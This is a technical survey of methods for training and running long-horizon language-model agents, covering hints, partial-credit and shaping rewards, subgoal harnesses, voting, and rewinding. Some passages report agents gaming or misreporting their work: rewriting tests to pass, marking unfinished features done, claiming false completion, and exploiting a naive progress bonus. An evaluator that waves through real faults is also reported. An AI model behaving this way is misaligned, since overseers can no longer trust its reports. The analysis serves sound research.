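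Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group of *G* runs contains both outcomes. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, it is *1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ*. For groups of eight:

| Success rate per run | Groups with no success | Groups with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
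| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

At a 1% success rate, it takes an average of 13 groups of eight runs to get one group that contains a success. If each run lasts three hours, one useful comparison takes roughly 300 hours of agent time. Larger groups help, but 72% of groups of 32 would still contain no success.

### Hints from a known solution

One remedy is to start the model part of the way through the task. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested this on mathematics problems, using a model with four billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They selected 256 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Their method has four steps:

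1. They take a written solution to each problem and cut it off at several evenly spaced points.
2. They find the shortest opening piece that lets the model reach the right answer at least once. If no piece works, they pick a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. They add this piece to the problem as a hint and instruct the model to study it and continue from there.
4. They train the model on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems, using its own continuations. The model never learns to reproduce the hint itself.

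The table shows the share of problems the model solved without hints after different kinds of training. AIME and HMMT are mathematics contests whose problems were not in the training set.

| Training | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
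| Hard problems with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |
| Imitating the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |

Ordinary training on the hard problems did better than one might expect. The untrained model's success rate was 0.6%, so about one group in 22 contained a success, which training could then quickly reinforce. Hints added about two points on a single attempt and about ten points over 16 attempts, so they mostly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. Because the model was trained on these same hard problems, the contest results are better evidence of general improvement.

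Hints mattered more when the training set also contained easy problems, as most training sets do. Without hints, adding 1,000 easy problems cut the success rate on hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. With hints, the rate on the same mixture was 14.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving what the model can already do at the expense of everything else. Some of the drop could also be because hard problems made up only a fifth of the mixture.

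The researchers also tried to produce more successes by making the model's word choices more random. The model solved about as many hard problems as before, and its output became steadily more erratic.

### Why success with a hint can carry over

Training with hints may not help a model that later has to work without them. In the ten-stage task with a 50% chance of success at each stage, an agent that gets one try per stage finishes about 0.1% of the time. A hint that completes the first eight stages raises this to 25%, and 90% of groups of eight attempts then contain a success. But if training on these groups improved only the last two stages, to 95% each, the agent would still finish only 0.35% of the time without the hint, and 97% of its groups would contain no success.

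So the model must also get better at reaching the point where the hint ends. Qu and colleagues suggest this happens because reasoning models go back over earlier work. A model that restates the hint, checks it and tries variations practices on states near the start of the problem, which it can also reach without the hint. To test this, they told the model not to restate or paraphrase any part of the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as their explanation predicts.

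POPE is similar to Go-Explore, which returns to a saved state and explores from there, but in POPE a person or a stronger model supplies the state. For the weather pipeline, the equivalent would be to start some training runs from a copy with the two crashes already fixed. It is uncertain whether this would work as well for agents, because POPE's experiments covered only mathematics.

### Hints that the model writes itself

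A fixed hint can become too strong as the model improves. If every attempt in a group succeeds with the hint, the model again learns nothing from the group. A group is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the success rate is 50%, so the ideal hint gives the model about an even chance of solving the problem. The hint that does this changes during training.

Liao and colleagues therefore have the model write its own hints during training by turning a reference solution into a short plan. The trainer uses hints only if every attempt in a group fails, and makes them more detailed if the next group fails too. Averaged over six benchmarks, the method beat plain GRPO by 2.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-4B. In a test on 4,500 very hard problems, hints that the model kept rewriting worked better than fixed hints or hints from a stronger model. The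 gains over GRPO are small, and the method needs a correct solution to every problem.

A hint can also do too much of the work. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast advice to try factoring an expression with a hint that gives the factors. The model might have thought of factoring by itself, whereas the second hint performs the critical step for it. They measure the difference with a quantity called hint reliance, *ρ*. For each successful run with the hint, they calculate how likely the model was to produce the same text with the hint and without it, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Averaging over the successful runs gives *ρ*, and they prove that

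*p ≥ pₕ · e^(−ρ)*

where *pₕ* is the success rate with the hint and *p* the rate without it. If a hint gives a 50% success rate and has a reliance of 1, the model must already succeed at least 18% of the time without it. With a reliance of 5, the guarantee falls to 0.3%.

The bound describes the current model, so it doesn't guarantee that training will help. On a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time, any hint that raises the rate to 50% must have a reliance of at least ln(500), or about 6.2. Reliance is still useful for choosing between hints, and Xia and colleagues use a version of it to train a second model to write hints. Their method outperformed both plain GRPO and earlier hint methods.

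### Credit for passed checks

Another remedy is to give failed runs different scores, so that the trainer can tell them apart. *T1* does this for command-line agents. Its model, from Tencent, has 122 billion parameters and trained on 15,000 synthetic tasks whose verifiers report each check separately. If a run passes *P* checks, its reward is

*r = P / 20*

The researchers calculate the reward for every task by dividing the number of checks passed by 20, even if the task has fewer checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. They wanted harder tasks to count for more, and had designed the tasks so that each check represents a roughly similar amount of work. But finishing the median task, which has only four checks, earns 0.2, less than half-finishing a task with 20. The last check is worth no more than the first, so the reward gives an agent no extra incentive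 to finish.

*T1* uses an older method, PPO, in which a second network called a critic learns to predict each run's score. The trainer compares the run with that prediction instead of with other runs in a group. This requires only one run per task, so the same computing power covers more tasks. The researchers first tried GRPO, the group method, which scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks. The PPO version scored 56.2% at step 10, a difference of four tasks.

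PPO training had raised the score from 49.4% to 64.0% by step 110, or from 44 to 57 of 89 tasks. Step 110 had the best score of the versions tested every ten steps on those same tasks, so a little of the gain may be luck. The average score on the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench rose from 23.6 to 27.9 out of 100.

It is unclear how much of this came from partial credit. An earlier attempt with binary reward reached only 47.2%, but it used different tasks and started from a weaker model with an untrained critic. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a matched comparison. Task quality also seems to have mattered, since training with the same reward on a larger, unfiltered set of tasks reached 59.9%.

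Training made the agent much more persistent. In one evaluation, it averaged 94 turns per task, compared with 31.5 before reinforcement learning. Its success rate also rose, from 58% to 78% on medium tasks but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. On six tasks it failed, the agent used between 164 and 473 turns and ran out of time. GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40 turns on the same tasks, though it had more room for text and its reasoning mode was on.

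To avoid waiting for the slowest runs, the trainer started 560 at each step, kept the first 512 to finish, and cancelled the rest. Slow runs come disproportionately from hard tasks, so the model got less practice on the tasks that partial credit was meant to help it learn.

### Rewarding movement without changing the goal

Counting the checks passed at the end shows which run got further but not which actions were responsible. A trainer could instead reward each step towards a subgoal as it happens, but a simple bonus is easy to exploit. Suppose the pipeline agent earns 0.1 whenever the format check changes from failing to passing, and 1 for finishing the task. It could earn 2, twice the reward for finishing, by breaking and repairing the format twenty times.

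Potential-based shaping, a method from the 1990s, closes this loophole. The trainer chooses a function *Φ(s)*, called the potential, that is higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the trainer adds

*F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

to the ordinary reward. Here *γ* is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 1, an agent that breaks the format loses exactly what it will gain by repairing it.

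To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each step once more than the last:

*[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)*

The terms for *s₁* and *s₂* appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The intermediate terms cancel in a run of any length, so after *n* steps the total is *γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)*, whatever route the run takes. If the trainer sets the potential to zero when a run ends, only *−Φ(s₀)* is left. All runs from the same starting state receive this amount, so it can't change which way of working has the highest expected reward.

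To keep the guarantee, a failed run that gets four checks to pass must lose all its extra reward at the end, so its total is the same as that of a run that achieved nothing. A trainer that compares only the totals of whole runs would still learn nothing from a group of failures. Shaping helps methods that estimate the value of each state, because useful information arrives earlier. According to Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, shaping is equivalent to starting such a method with *Φ* as its initial estimate of each state's value. To give failed runs lasting credit for their progress, a trainer has to relax the rule.

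### A learned measure of progress

Wang and colleagues do relax it in MiRA, a method for training agents that use websites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro splits each task into subgoals. For example, it splits a task about the to-do list on GitLab, a site for software projects, into logging in, going to the list, reviewing it and opening the first item. A second network, the potential critic, learns from successful runs to estimate progress. Its training labels rise evenly between subgoals, so if a run completes the second of four subgoals at step 4 and the third at step 8, the label at step 6 is 0.625, halfway between 0.5 and 0.75.

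During training, the agent receives a small reward whenever the estimate rises and loses some when it falls. But the critic keeps learning, so the potential changes over time, and the formula doesn't subtract earlier rewards when a run fails. The researchers acknowledge that the proof therefore doesn't apply.

On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 web tasks, MiRA raised the success rate of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 6.4% to 43.0%. The progress reward accounted for about eight points of that gain, or 13 tasks. Imitating successful runs had already brought the model to 30.9%, and the same reinforcement learning without the potential critic reached about 35%.

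The agent also failed differently. The share of runs that got stuck partway fell from about 33% after imitation to 21%, while the share that stopped at the wrong page or with the wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues see this as progress because the agent now gets far enough to give an answer. They also note that training rewards successful endings so strongly that agents learn to end runs even when success is uncertain.

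MiRA helps little when an agent can't reach the first subgoal, because the estimate of progress then barely changes. A hint that starts the agent further along could be more useful for such tasks.

### Badly chosen milestones

A progress reward depends on the quality of its milestones, and an agent may succeed without reaching all of them. Wang and colleagues checked their subgoals against the final results. Runs that completed every subgoal finished the task 79% of the time, but 40% of successful runs skipped at least one. The fraction of subgoals completed was a better guide, ranking a successful run above a failed one 84% of the time. These runs came from an agent already trained with MiRA to pursue such subgoals, so the figures may overstate how well subgoals track success.

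*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives milestones from the training runs. It merges a group of runs into a map of the states the agent visited. A state on the path of successful runs can become a milestone, and a state that keeps recurring only in failed runs can become a trap. The agent earns credit for moving towards milestones and loses credit for moving towards traps.

The method gives more weight to states that are more common in successful runs than in failed ones, because a state can appear in successful runs without being important. Almost every shopping run, for example, passes through a search page, whether or not the agent buys the right item. The method then checks whether entering the state brought the agent closer to the goal, and whether that move led to better results than other moves from the same place.

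The researchers tested each part on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. They started from GraphGPO, an earlier method that gives credit only for getting closer to a successful final state.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones with equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
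| Milestones weighted by reliability | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Weighted, with checks on local progress | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Unweighted milestones did slightly worse than no milestones, by only one or two points but on both benchmarks. The full method's advantage on WebShop is also uncertain, because GraphGPO's developers reported 78.7% for their own system, which matches *MileGPO*'s score within rounding.

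*MileGPO* needs a successful run to identify milestones, so it cannot find any in a group where every run fails. It also ignores moves away from a milestone, so an agent could in principle leave one and return for more credit. Qian and colleagues state that their rule lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

### Partial credit that failed runs keep

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) keep part of the guarantee while still giving credit to failed runs. They list the intermediate results in a reference solution, such as the lemmas in a proof, and count how many the model has reached. The reward for each segment of a run is the increase in this count. As in shaping, the intermediate counts cancel, so the rewards add up to the final count.

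On its own, this rule could score a correct shortcut below a failed run. A run that reaches four of five points and then fails would score 4, while a run that reaches the answer directly by a different route would score 1. So the method also counts an intermediate point as reached once the model has reached everything that depends on it. Because the final answer depends on all the intermediate points, any correct solution gets the full score and no failed run can match it.

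The proof assumes that some policy reaches the answer every time. If none does, partial credit can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose one policy always reaches four of five points but never finishes, so its average score is 0.8. Another solves the problem 60% of the time and otherwise reaches one point, for an average of 0.68. The first policy scores higher under the point reward, although it would score zero under binary reward.

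### From synthetic tasks to real ones

Point matching did best on synthetic problems. Fu and colleagues generated arithmetic puzzles that take a set number of dependent steps and trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in several ways. The table shows the share of puzzles the model solved after each kind of training.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13% | 6% | 6% |
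| Binary reward | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Points, one score for the whole run | 76% | 33% | 9% |
| Points, scored by segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

On eight-step puzzles, successes were common enough for binary reward to work. On 16-step puzzles, the model learned almost nothing from binary reward but reached 42% with point matching. Scoring by segment helped most on the longest puzzles, presumably because a single score for the whole run treats good and bad steps alike.

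The gains were much smaller on real mathematics. After training on hard problems, point matching solved 25.8% of the training problems, compared with 20.3% for binary reward. On separate test problems, the figures were 45.9% and 44.1%. Point matching scored 2.5 percentage points higher on HMMT 2025 and 2.5 lower on AIME 2025. The reward was probably less accurate than in the synthetic puzzles, where the intermediate results are known exactly. For the real problems, one AI model wrote the reference solutions and another judged which points each run had reached.

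Point matching beat POPE on a version of POPE's hard problems. But Fu and colleagues describe POPE as instructing the model to continue without restating the hint. That instruction reduced transfer in POPE's experiments, so if they used it in the comparison, they may have tested a weaker version of POPE.

*T1* shows that training on synthetic tasks can carry over to harder and more realistic ones. The agent trained on 15,000 tasks, none of them from the three benchmarks, and its scores rose on all three. However, it used the same harness in training and testing, so part of what it learned may be specific to that harness.

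### How long the training examples are

The length limit during training can also affect when a model stops. In the experiments on POPE's problems, Fu and colleagues limited some training runs to 4,000 tokens and others to 8,000, then tested both models with 16,000. The model trained with the 4,000-token limit did better, because the other had learned to guess early and stop. The researchers suspect that 8,000 tokens was just enough for a rushed attempt to succeed occasionally, so training rewarded rushing. At 4,000 tokens the model never finished, and all its reward came from intermediate results.

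*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, from October 2026, varies how much of each example is used for training, not how long the agent's own runs can be or how hard the tasks are. The researchers took complete runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and cut each one off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate what remained, without reinforcement learning.

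Each model made eight attempts at every task in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench.

| Tokens kept from each example | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in all eight attempts | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Successes after recovering from an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Hours of training | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

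The paper concludes that the 4K model stops too soon, the 12K model recovers well from errors, and the 16K model continues for too long, correcting work that is already good enough. The first conclusion is plausible given how the examples were cut. The 4K model's training examples include endings only from runs that finished within 4,000 tokens, so it may learn to end runs early. They also include little of the checking and repair that come late in long runs.

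The evidence about recovery is weaker than the raw counts suggest. The 12K model had more successes after errors than the 4K model, but it also had more successes overall, and the share of successes that were recoveries fell from 78% to 74%.

The main sign of over-persistence at 16K is that successful runs took 12.7 rounds on average, compared with 10.8 at 12K, with no increase in successes. The extra rounds could be needless corrections or useful checks. The 16K model solved 9 tasks only once or twice in eight attempts, compared with 12 for the 12K model, so it was somewhat more consistent on the tasks it could solve. All these runs are very short compared with those in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the best cut-off for agents that work for hours could be quite different.

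A further experiment suggests that the longer examples were not harmful in themselves. The researchers first trained the model on the openings of the runs, then used it to score how predictable the later parts were and continued training on the most predictable ones. With the same 16K cut-off, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts rose from 9 to 14. Using only half of the long examples still gave 122 successes and took 23% less training time. Late stages of a run vary more than early ones, and a small model apparently learns more from late stages that resemble what it can already do.

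## Splitting a long task and saving progress during a run

Most people who use agents can't retrain the model, but they can change how the agent runs. The harness can split a task into parts, check each part and save the finished ones, so that a later failure doesn't ruin the whole task.

### Choosing and ordering subgoals

A subgoal is most useful if the agent can check it before the rest of the task is done. "Understand the pipeline" is a poor subgoal because no test can confirm it. The pipeline agent could instead split its task like this:

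| Part | What it needs first | A check the agent can run |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file | Nothing | Count the stations that load |
| Leave out missing readings | Files that load | Compare the number left out with the number of blanks and "none" entries |
| Convert to Celsius | Files that load | Look for stations that are implausibly hot or cold |
| Assign readings to local days | Files that load, with the hour kept | Work out the days around a clock change by hand |
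| Calculate daily averages | All of the above | Recalculate a few by hand |
| Write the table | Daily averages | Run the public format check |

The middle column would have warned the agent that discarded the hour of each reading that a later part needed it.

The order of steps matters most when one of them can't be undone. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MettleBench, its benchmark of 82 engineering tasks. An agent has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and recover work from deleted branches. That work survives only as old versions that no branch points to, and the last step in removing the passwords deletes all such versions. An agent that removes the passwords first therefore destroys the work it was supposed to recover.

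The agent also has to revise its plan, since many faults appear only as the work advances. Wang and colleagues, who trained web agents with MiRA, also tested subgoals without any training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a checklist of subgoals for each task. At every step it reviewed its past actions and screenshots, marked the subgoals it had reached, and planned new actions to reach any that remained.

The success rate on WebArena-Lite rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, or from 38 to 53 of 165 tasks. On GitLab it rose from 30% to 50%, but on Reddit the agent solved one task fewer. The same model did the work and checked it, and the reviews gave it more opportunity to reason, so the checklist may not account for the whole gain.

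### One feature per session

Some projects involve more text than a model can read at once, so the agent has to work in several sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes two ways Claude Opus 4.5 failed when asked to build a copy of the company's chat website from a one-line instruction. The agent tended to attempt everything at once and reach the text limit halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what it had been doing. Later in the project, a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job finished.

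Anthropic's solution was to keep the state of the project in files. The first session writes no features. It prepares:

- a list of required features, over 200 for the chat website, each with steps for testing it and a mark that says it is failing
- a log of what each session has done
- a script that starts the application
- a first saved version in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files

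In every later session, the agent reads the log and the Git history, starts the application and tests whether the basics still work. It then picks the most important unfinished feature and works only on that. When the feature passes its test, the agent marks it as passing, saves a new version and updates the log. If a change breaks something, the agent can use Git to restore a working version.

The agent checks its own work, and this is the weak point. It tended to mark features as finished after narrow tests. It did much better once Anthropic had it operate the website through a browser, as a user would. Even then, it couldn't see the browser's built-in pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them had more bugs.

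An agent could also make a feature "pass" by rewriting its test. The instructions therefore let it change only whether a feature is marked as passing. Anthropic also stored the list as JSON, a data format the model was less likely to overwrite than an ordinary text document. The format doesn't itself prevent harmful edits, as a summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026) notes. Keeping the list where the agent can't write to it would be safer.

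Anthropic gives no success rates for this harness. A follow-up in March 2026 included a direct comparison, but of only two runs, both building a program for making video games. In the first, one agent worked alone. In the second, a planner expanded the instruction into a specification, a builder worked through it one feature at a time, and a separate evaluator tested each stage by using the program. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed on the criteria for finishing it; one stage had 27. If a stage fell short, the builder got a list of faults to fix.

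The lone agent's program looked fine, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The other run produced playable games, but it cost over 20 times as much and used a separate evaluator, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of splitting the task. The evaluator also needed several rounds of adjustment. At first it would find a real fault, conclude that it was minor, and approve the work.

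### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits a task as finely as possible. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least *2ᴰ − 1* moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. When asked for the whole solution at once, leading models of the time could handle five or six disks before their success rate dropped to zero.

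The researchers' system, MAKER, makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call receives a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The new position is all that the next move needs from the work so far. The harness checks each move by voting:

1. It asks for the same move several times, in separate calls.
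2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because confused answers tend to look like this.
3. It accepts the first answer that is *k* votes ahead of every other answer. With *k* = 3, an answer can win by 3–0 or 4–1, while a score of 3–1 leads to another vote.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half. In the worst case all the wrong votes agree with each other, and the right move then wins with probability

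*1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)*

Raising this probability to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. At 99.9% accuracy, a model without voting would make about 1,000 mistakes in 1,048,575 moves. Requiring a lead of *k* = 2 votes gives a 35% chance of making no mistakes, and *k* = 3 raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. For a 95% chance of success at this accuracy, a thousand moves need a lead of two votes and a million need a lead of three.

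GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length, solved the 20-disk puzzle this way without error. Voting works only if the calls rarely make the same mistake. In a trial of 10,000 moves with two attempts at each, no move went wrong twice. In the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting. When long or malformed answers were included, more moves got two wrong answers in a row than chance would predict. Discarding these answers removed some of the repeated errors.

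Few real tasks can be split this finely. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined what a step was, so the model only had to follow instructions. The puzzle's state fits in a few lines, whereas the weather pipeline's state includes its code and forty station files. Voting also requires answers to match exactly, as correct puzzle moves do, but two good repairs to a program are rarely identical. The researchers suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though its judgments could also be wrong.

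Exact matches between calls quickly become rare as steps get larger. At 99% accuracy per move, a usable vote takes about 2.7 times as much compute per move when each call covers 100 moves, and about 23,000 times as much when each covers 1,000. Voting also fails when most calls make the same mistake. For example, if most of them overlook the clock change, the vote selects a faulty program.

The pipeline agent could still use voting for narrow questions, such as which column of a station's file holds the temperature and whether the values are in Fahrenheit. These have short answers that can match exactly.

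### Keeping count of finished work

Some tasks consist of many similar items, and an agent can fail them simply by losing count. PushBench, a benchmark described by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asks agents to complete a set number of items, *N*, within a fixed number of steps. The verifier counts the distinct items it has accepted, so submitting the same item twice earns nothing. The run succeeds when this count reaches *N*. The researchers define three ways in which an agent can misjudge its progress:

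- False completion is ending the run with a claim to have finished while the count is below *N*.
- Premature stopping is ending the run without that claim, or turning to the user with a question, while the count is below *N*.
- Reported-count error is the gap between the agent's count and the verifier's, divided by *N*. An agent that reports 50 items out of 50 when only 40 are valid has an error of 0.2.

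Premature stopping is broader than early abandonment, because it includes agents that couldn't have found any more items.

The benchmark has two main sets of tasks. In the 36 scanning tasks, the agent searches three software projects for 10, 25, 50 or 100 items that fit a description, such as certain test files. In the other 24 tasks, it must complete between 3 and 20 small jobs from a backlog, such as repairing a file's metadata. Cai and colleagues kept the items fairly easy so that failures would mostly reflect poor persistence.

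They compared three controllers, the part of the harness that handles the agent's actions:

- The standard controller carries out each action and lets the agent stop whenever it chooses.
- The verifier-gated controller refuses to end the run until the count reaches *N*, but stores nothing to help the agent get there.
- The state-tracking controller also blocks early exits and keeps a record of the work. In scanning tasks it remembers submitted items and visited search pages, removes duplicates, and replaces a repeated search with the next unseen page. In backlog tasks it records which jobs are pending, attempted or passed, steers the agent back to unfinished ones and directs it to run the checker after an edit.

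The table shows success rates. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two agent frameworks, PushBench's own and one called LangGraph.

| Task and model | Standard | Exit blocked | Work tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning, GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8%, 8.3% | 8.3%, 2.8% | 72.2%, 72.2% |
| Scanning, GPT-4.1 | 30.6%, 30.6% | 33.3%, 38.9% | 72.2%, 72.2% |
| Scanning, GPT-5.4 | 30.6%, 16.7% | 47.2%, 22.2% | 69.4%, 77.8% |
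| Backlog, GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Backlog, GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 29.2% |
| Backlog, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

Preventing agents from quitting changed scanning success by between −6 and +17 percentage points and turned no failed backlog tasks into successes. Quitting was often not the main problem. When GPT-4.1 mini scanned under the standard controller, almost nine in ten of its submissions were duplicates. An agent that can't quit and doesn't keep track of what it has already done can keep resubmitting the same items until it runs out of steps.

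Part of the state-tracking controller's gain came from doing some of the agent's work, beyond reminding it of its progress. In a further test with GPT-4.1, removing duplicates did no better than blocking the exit. Remembering search pages raised success to 44.4%, with or without removing duplicates. Success reached 72.2% only when the controller also kept a buffer of documents that had appeared in searches and used it for submissions. GPT-5.4 got no backlog jobs accepted under the first two controllers, which suggests trouble with the procedure more than a tendency to quit early.

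A strong model with a general-purpose memory can do as well without this controller. The researchers tested two memory systems that let the agent decide when to stop. With GPT-4.1 mini, agents using these systems solved 0% and 5.6% of the scanning tasks, but with GPT-5.4 both solved 72.2%. On the backlog tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 45.8% and 41.7% with the memory systems, compared with 25.0% with tracking. In a separate set of coding repairs, tracking raised success from zero to about 40% in the two basic frameworks. The coding agent Aider solved 91.7% with or without tracking, so a good harness may already provide most of the same benefit.

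Commercial agents also had trouble with large counts. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each solved seven of nine scanning tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine that required 100. Telling them to keep a checklist of accepted items, rejected items and searched pages changed neither figure. The average number of valid items stayed high in the 100-item tasks, so many of the failed runs probably found a large share of the items. With so few tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain. Both agents scored three of nine with both sets of instructions, so something in the tasks, such as items that rarely appear in searches, may explain part of the drop.

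### Continue, restart or go back

When a check fails, the agent can continue from where it is, start over with notes, or return to an earlier saved state, as Go-Explore did in video games. Zhuang and colleagues compared these options on MettleBench. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order, and the agent can't see the full list. Whenever the agent submits its work, the verifier reports the first requirement that fails. Runs have no time or step limit and end when every requirement passes or when five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

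An agent that continues keeps its files and history and receives the verifier's message. An agent that restarts gets the original files and an empty history. The harness also gives it a record of every earlier failure, compiled from the verifier's output.

The third option uses AgentRewind, which saves the agent's context and workspace files before each call to the model. After a failure, the agent decides whether to go back. If it does, it picks a saved point and writes a note about what it tried, what turned out to be wrong and what to try instead. The harness then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note.

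| Benchmark and model | Continue | Restart with notes | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

One MettleBench task shows how going back can work better than both alternatives. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were broken on purpose for use in tests and had to stay unchanged. The agent repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files.

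The agent that continued made new broken files that didn't match the originals, and it finished with nine of ten requirements met. Restarting brought back the original files but lost the repairs. The restarted agent made 26 more attempts, each of which missed something, and finished with eight requirements met. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it had run the cataloguing program, with its repairs intact and a note about the setting, and met all ten.

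MettleBench probably favours going back, because many of its tasks involve operations that are hard to undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, going back solved only four more of the 89 tasks than continuing did, and restarting did worse than continuing, perhaps because there was less damage to undo and more good work to lose. For GPT-5.4 mini on MettleBench, the difference in success between going back and restarting was not statistically significant. Better notes may account for some of the gap between going back and restarting, because the agent writes its own notes when it goes back, while the harness compiles them for a restart.

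The researchers also removed parts of AgentRewind one at a time:

| Version | Success on MettleBench, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

The last two versions did worse than simply continuing (62.2%). If the harness restores the context but not the files, the agent's history no longer matches its workspace. Pakhomov and colleagues found something similar when they hid a mistake from an agent's history but left it in the grid. Without a note, the agent has no record of what went wrong and can easily make the same decision again, as in Gumaan's test of clearing the history.

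AgentRewind also includes a version of the restart test for early abandonment. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had ended after five failures on the same requirement and resumed each one twice from identical copies. Agents that could only continue succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 30% for those that could also go back. Whether a run could still succeed therefore depended partly on what the harness allowed the agent to do.

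Suppose the pipeline agent notices that it can't assign readings to local days because it discarded the hour. If it continues, it has to add the hour back into everything it has written since. If it restarts, it faces both crashes again, though its notes should make them quick to fix. If it goes back to the version before it dropped the hour, it keeps the crash repairs but loses any good work it did afterwards, such as the conversion to Celsius. It could save some of that work by describing the conversion in its note.

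A rewind restores only the files in the workspace, so it would not retract the faulty table if the agent had already published it. The system also relies on an outside check to detect errors, so it wouldn't help an agent that overlooks the clock change.

### Bad splits and stale notes

If a plan is wrong, every session that follows it repeats the error. Anthropic had its planner describe what the program should do and leave most technical details to the builder, because a wrong detail in the specification could affect everything built on it. An error would spread in the same way if the plan for the weather pipeline listed the hour as unnecessary, since an agent could complete its part in each session without noticing the mistake.

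Parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. For example, one session might convert readings to Celsius as the program loads them, while another adds a conversion just before computing the averages. Both pieces could pass their own tests, but the complete pipeline would convert the temperatures twice. Later work can also break a part that used to pass, so a harness should recheck finished parts. MettleBench's verifier does this by starting from the first requirement at every submission.

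Old notes can mislead an agent. A feature marked as passing may have broken since, which is why Anthropic's harness tests basic functionality before starting anything new. Notes also take up space in the context. In the MettleBench tasks with the most restarts, the record of earlier failures grew to a few hundred lines. A wrong explanation of a failure may be worse than none, because it can steer every later attempt away from the right fix. Storing a test with each claim helps, because the next session can rerun the test.

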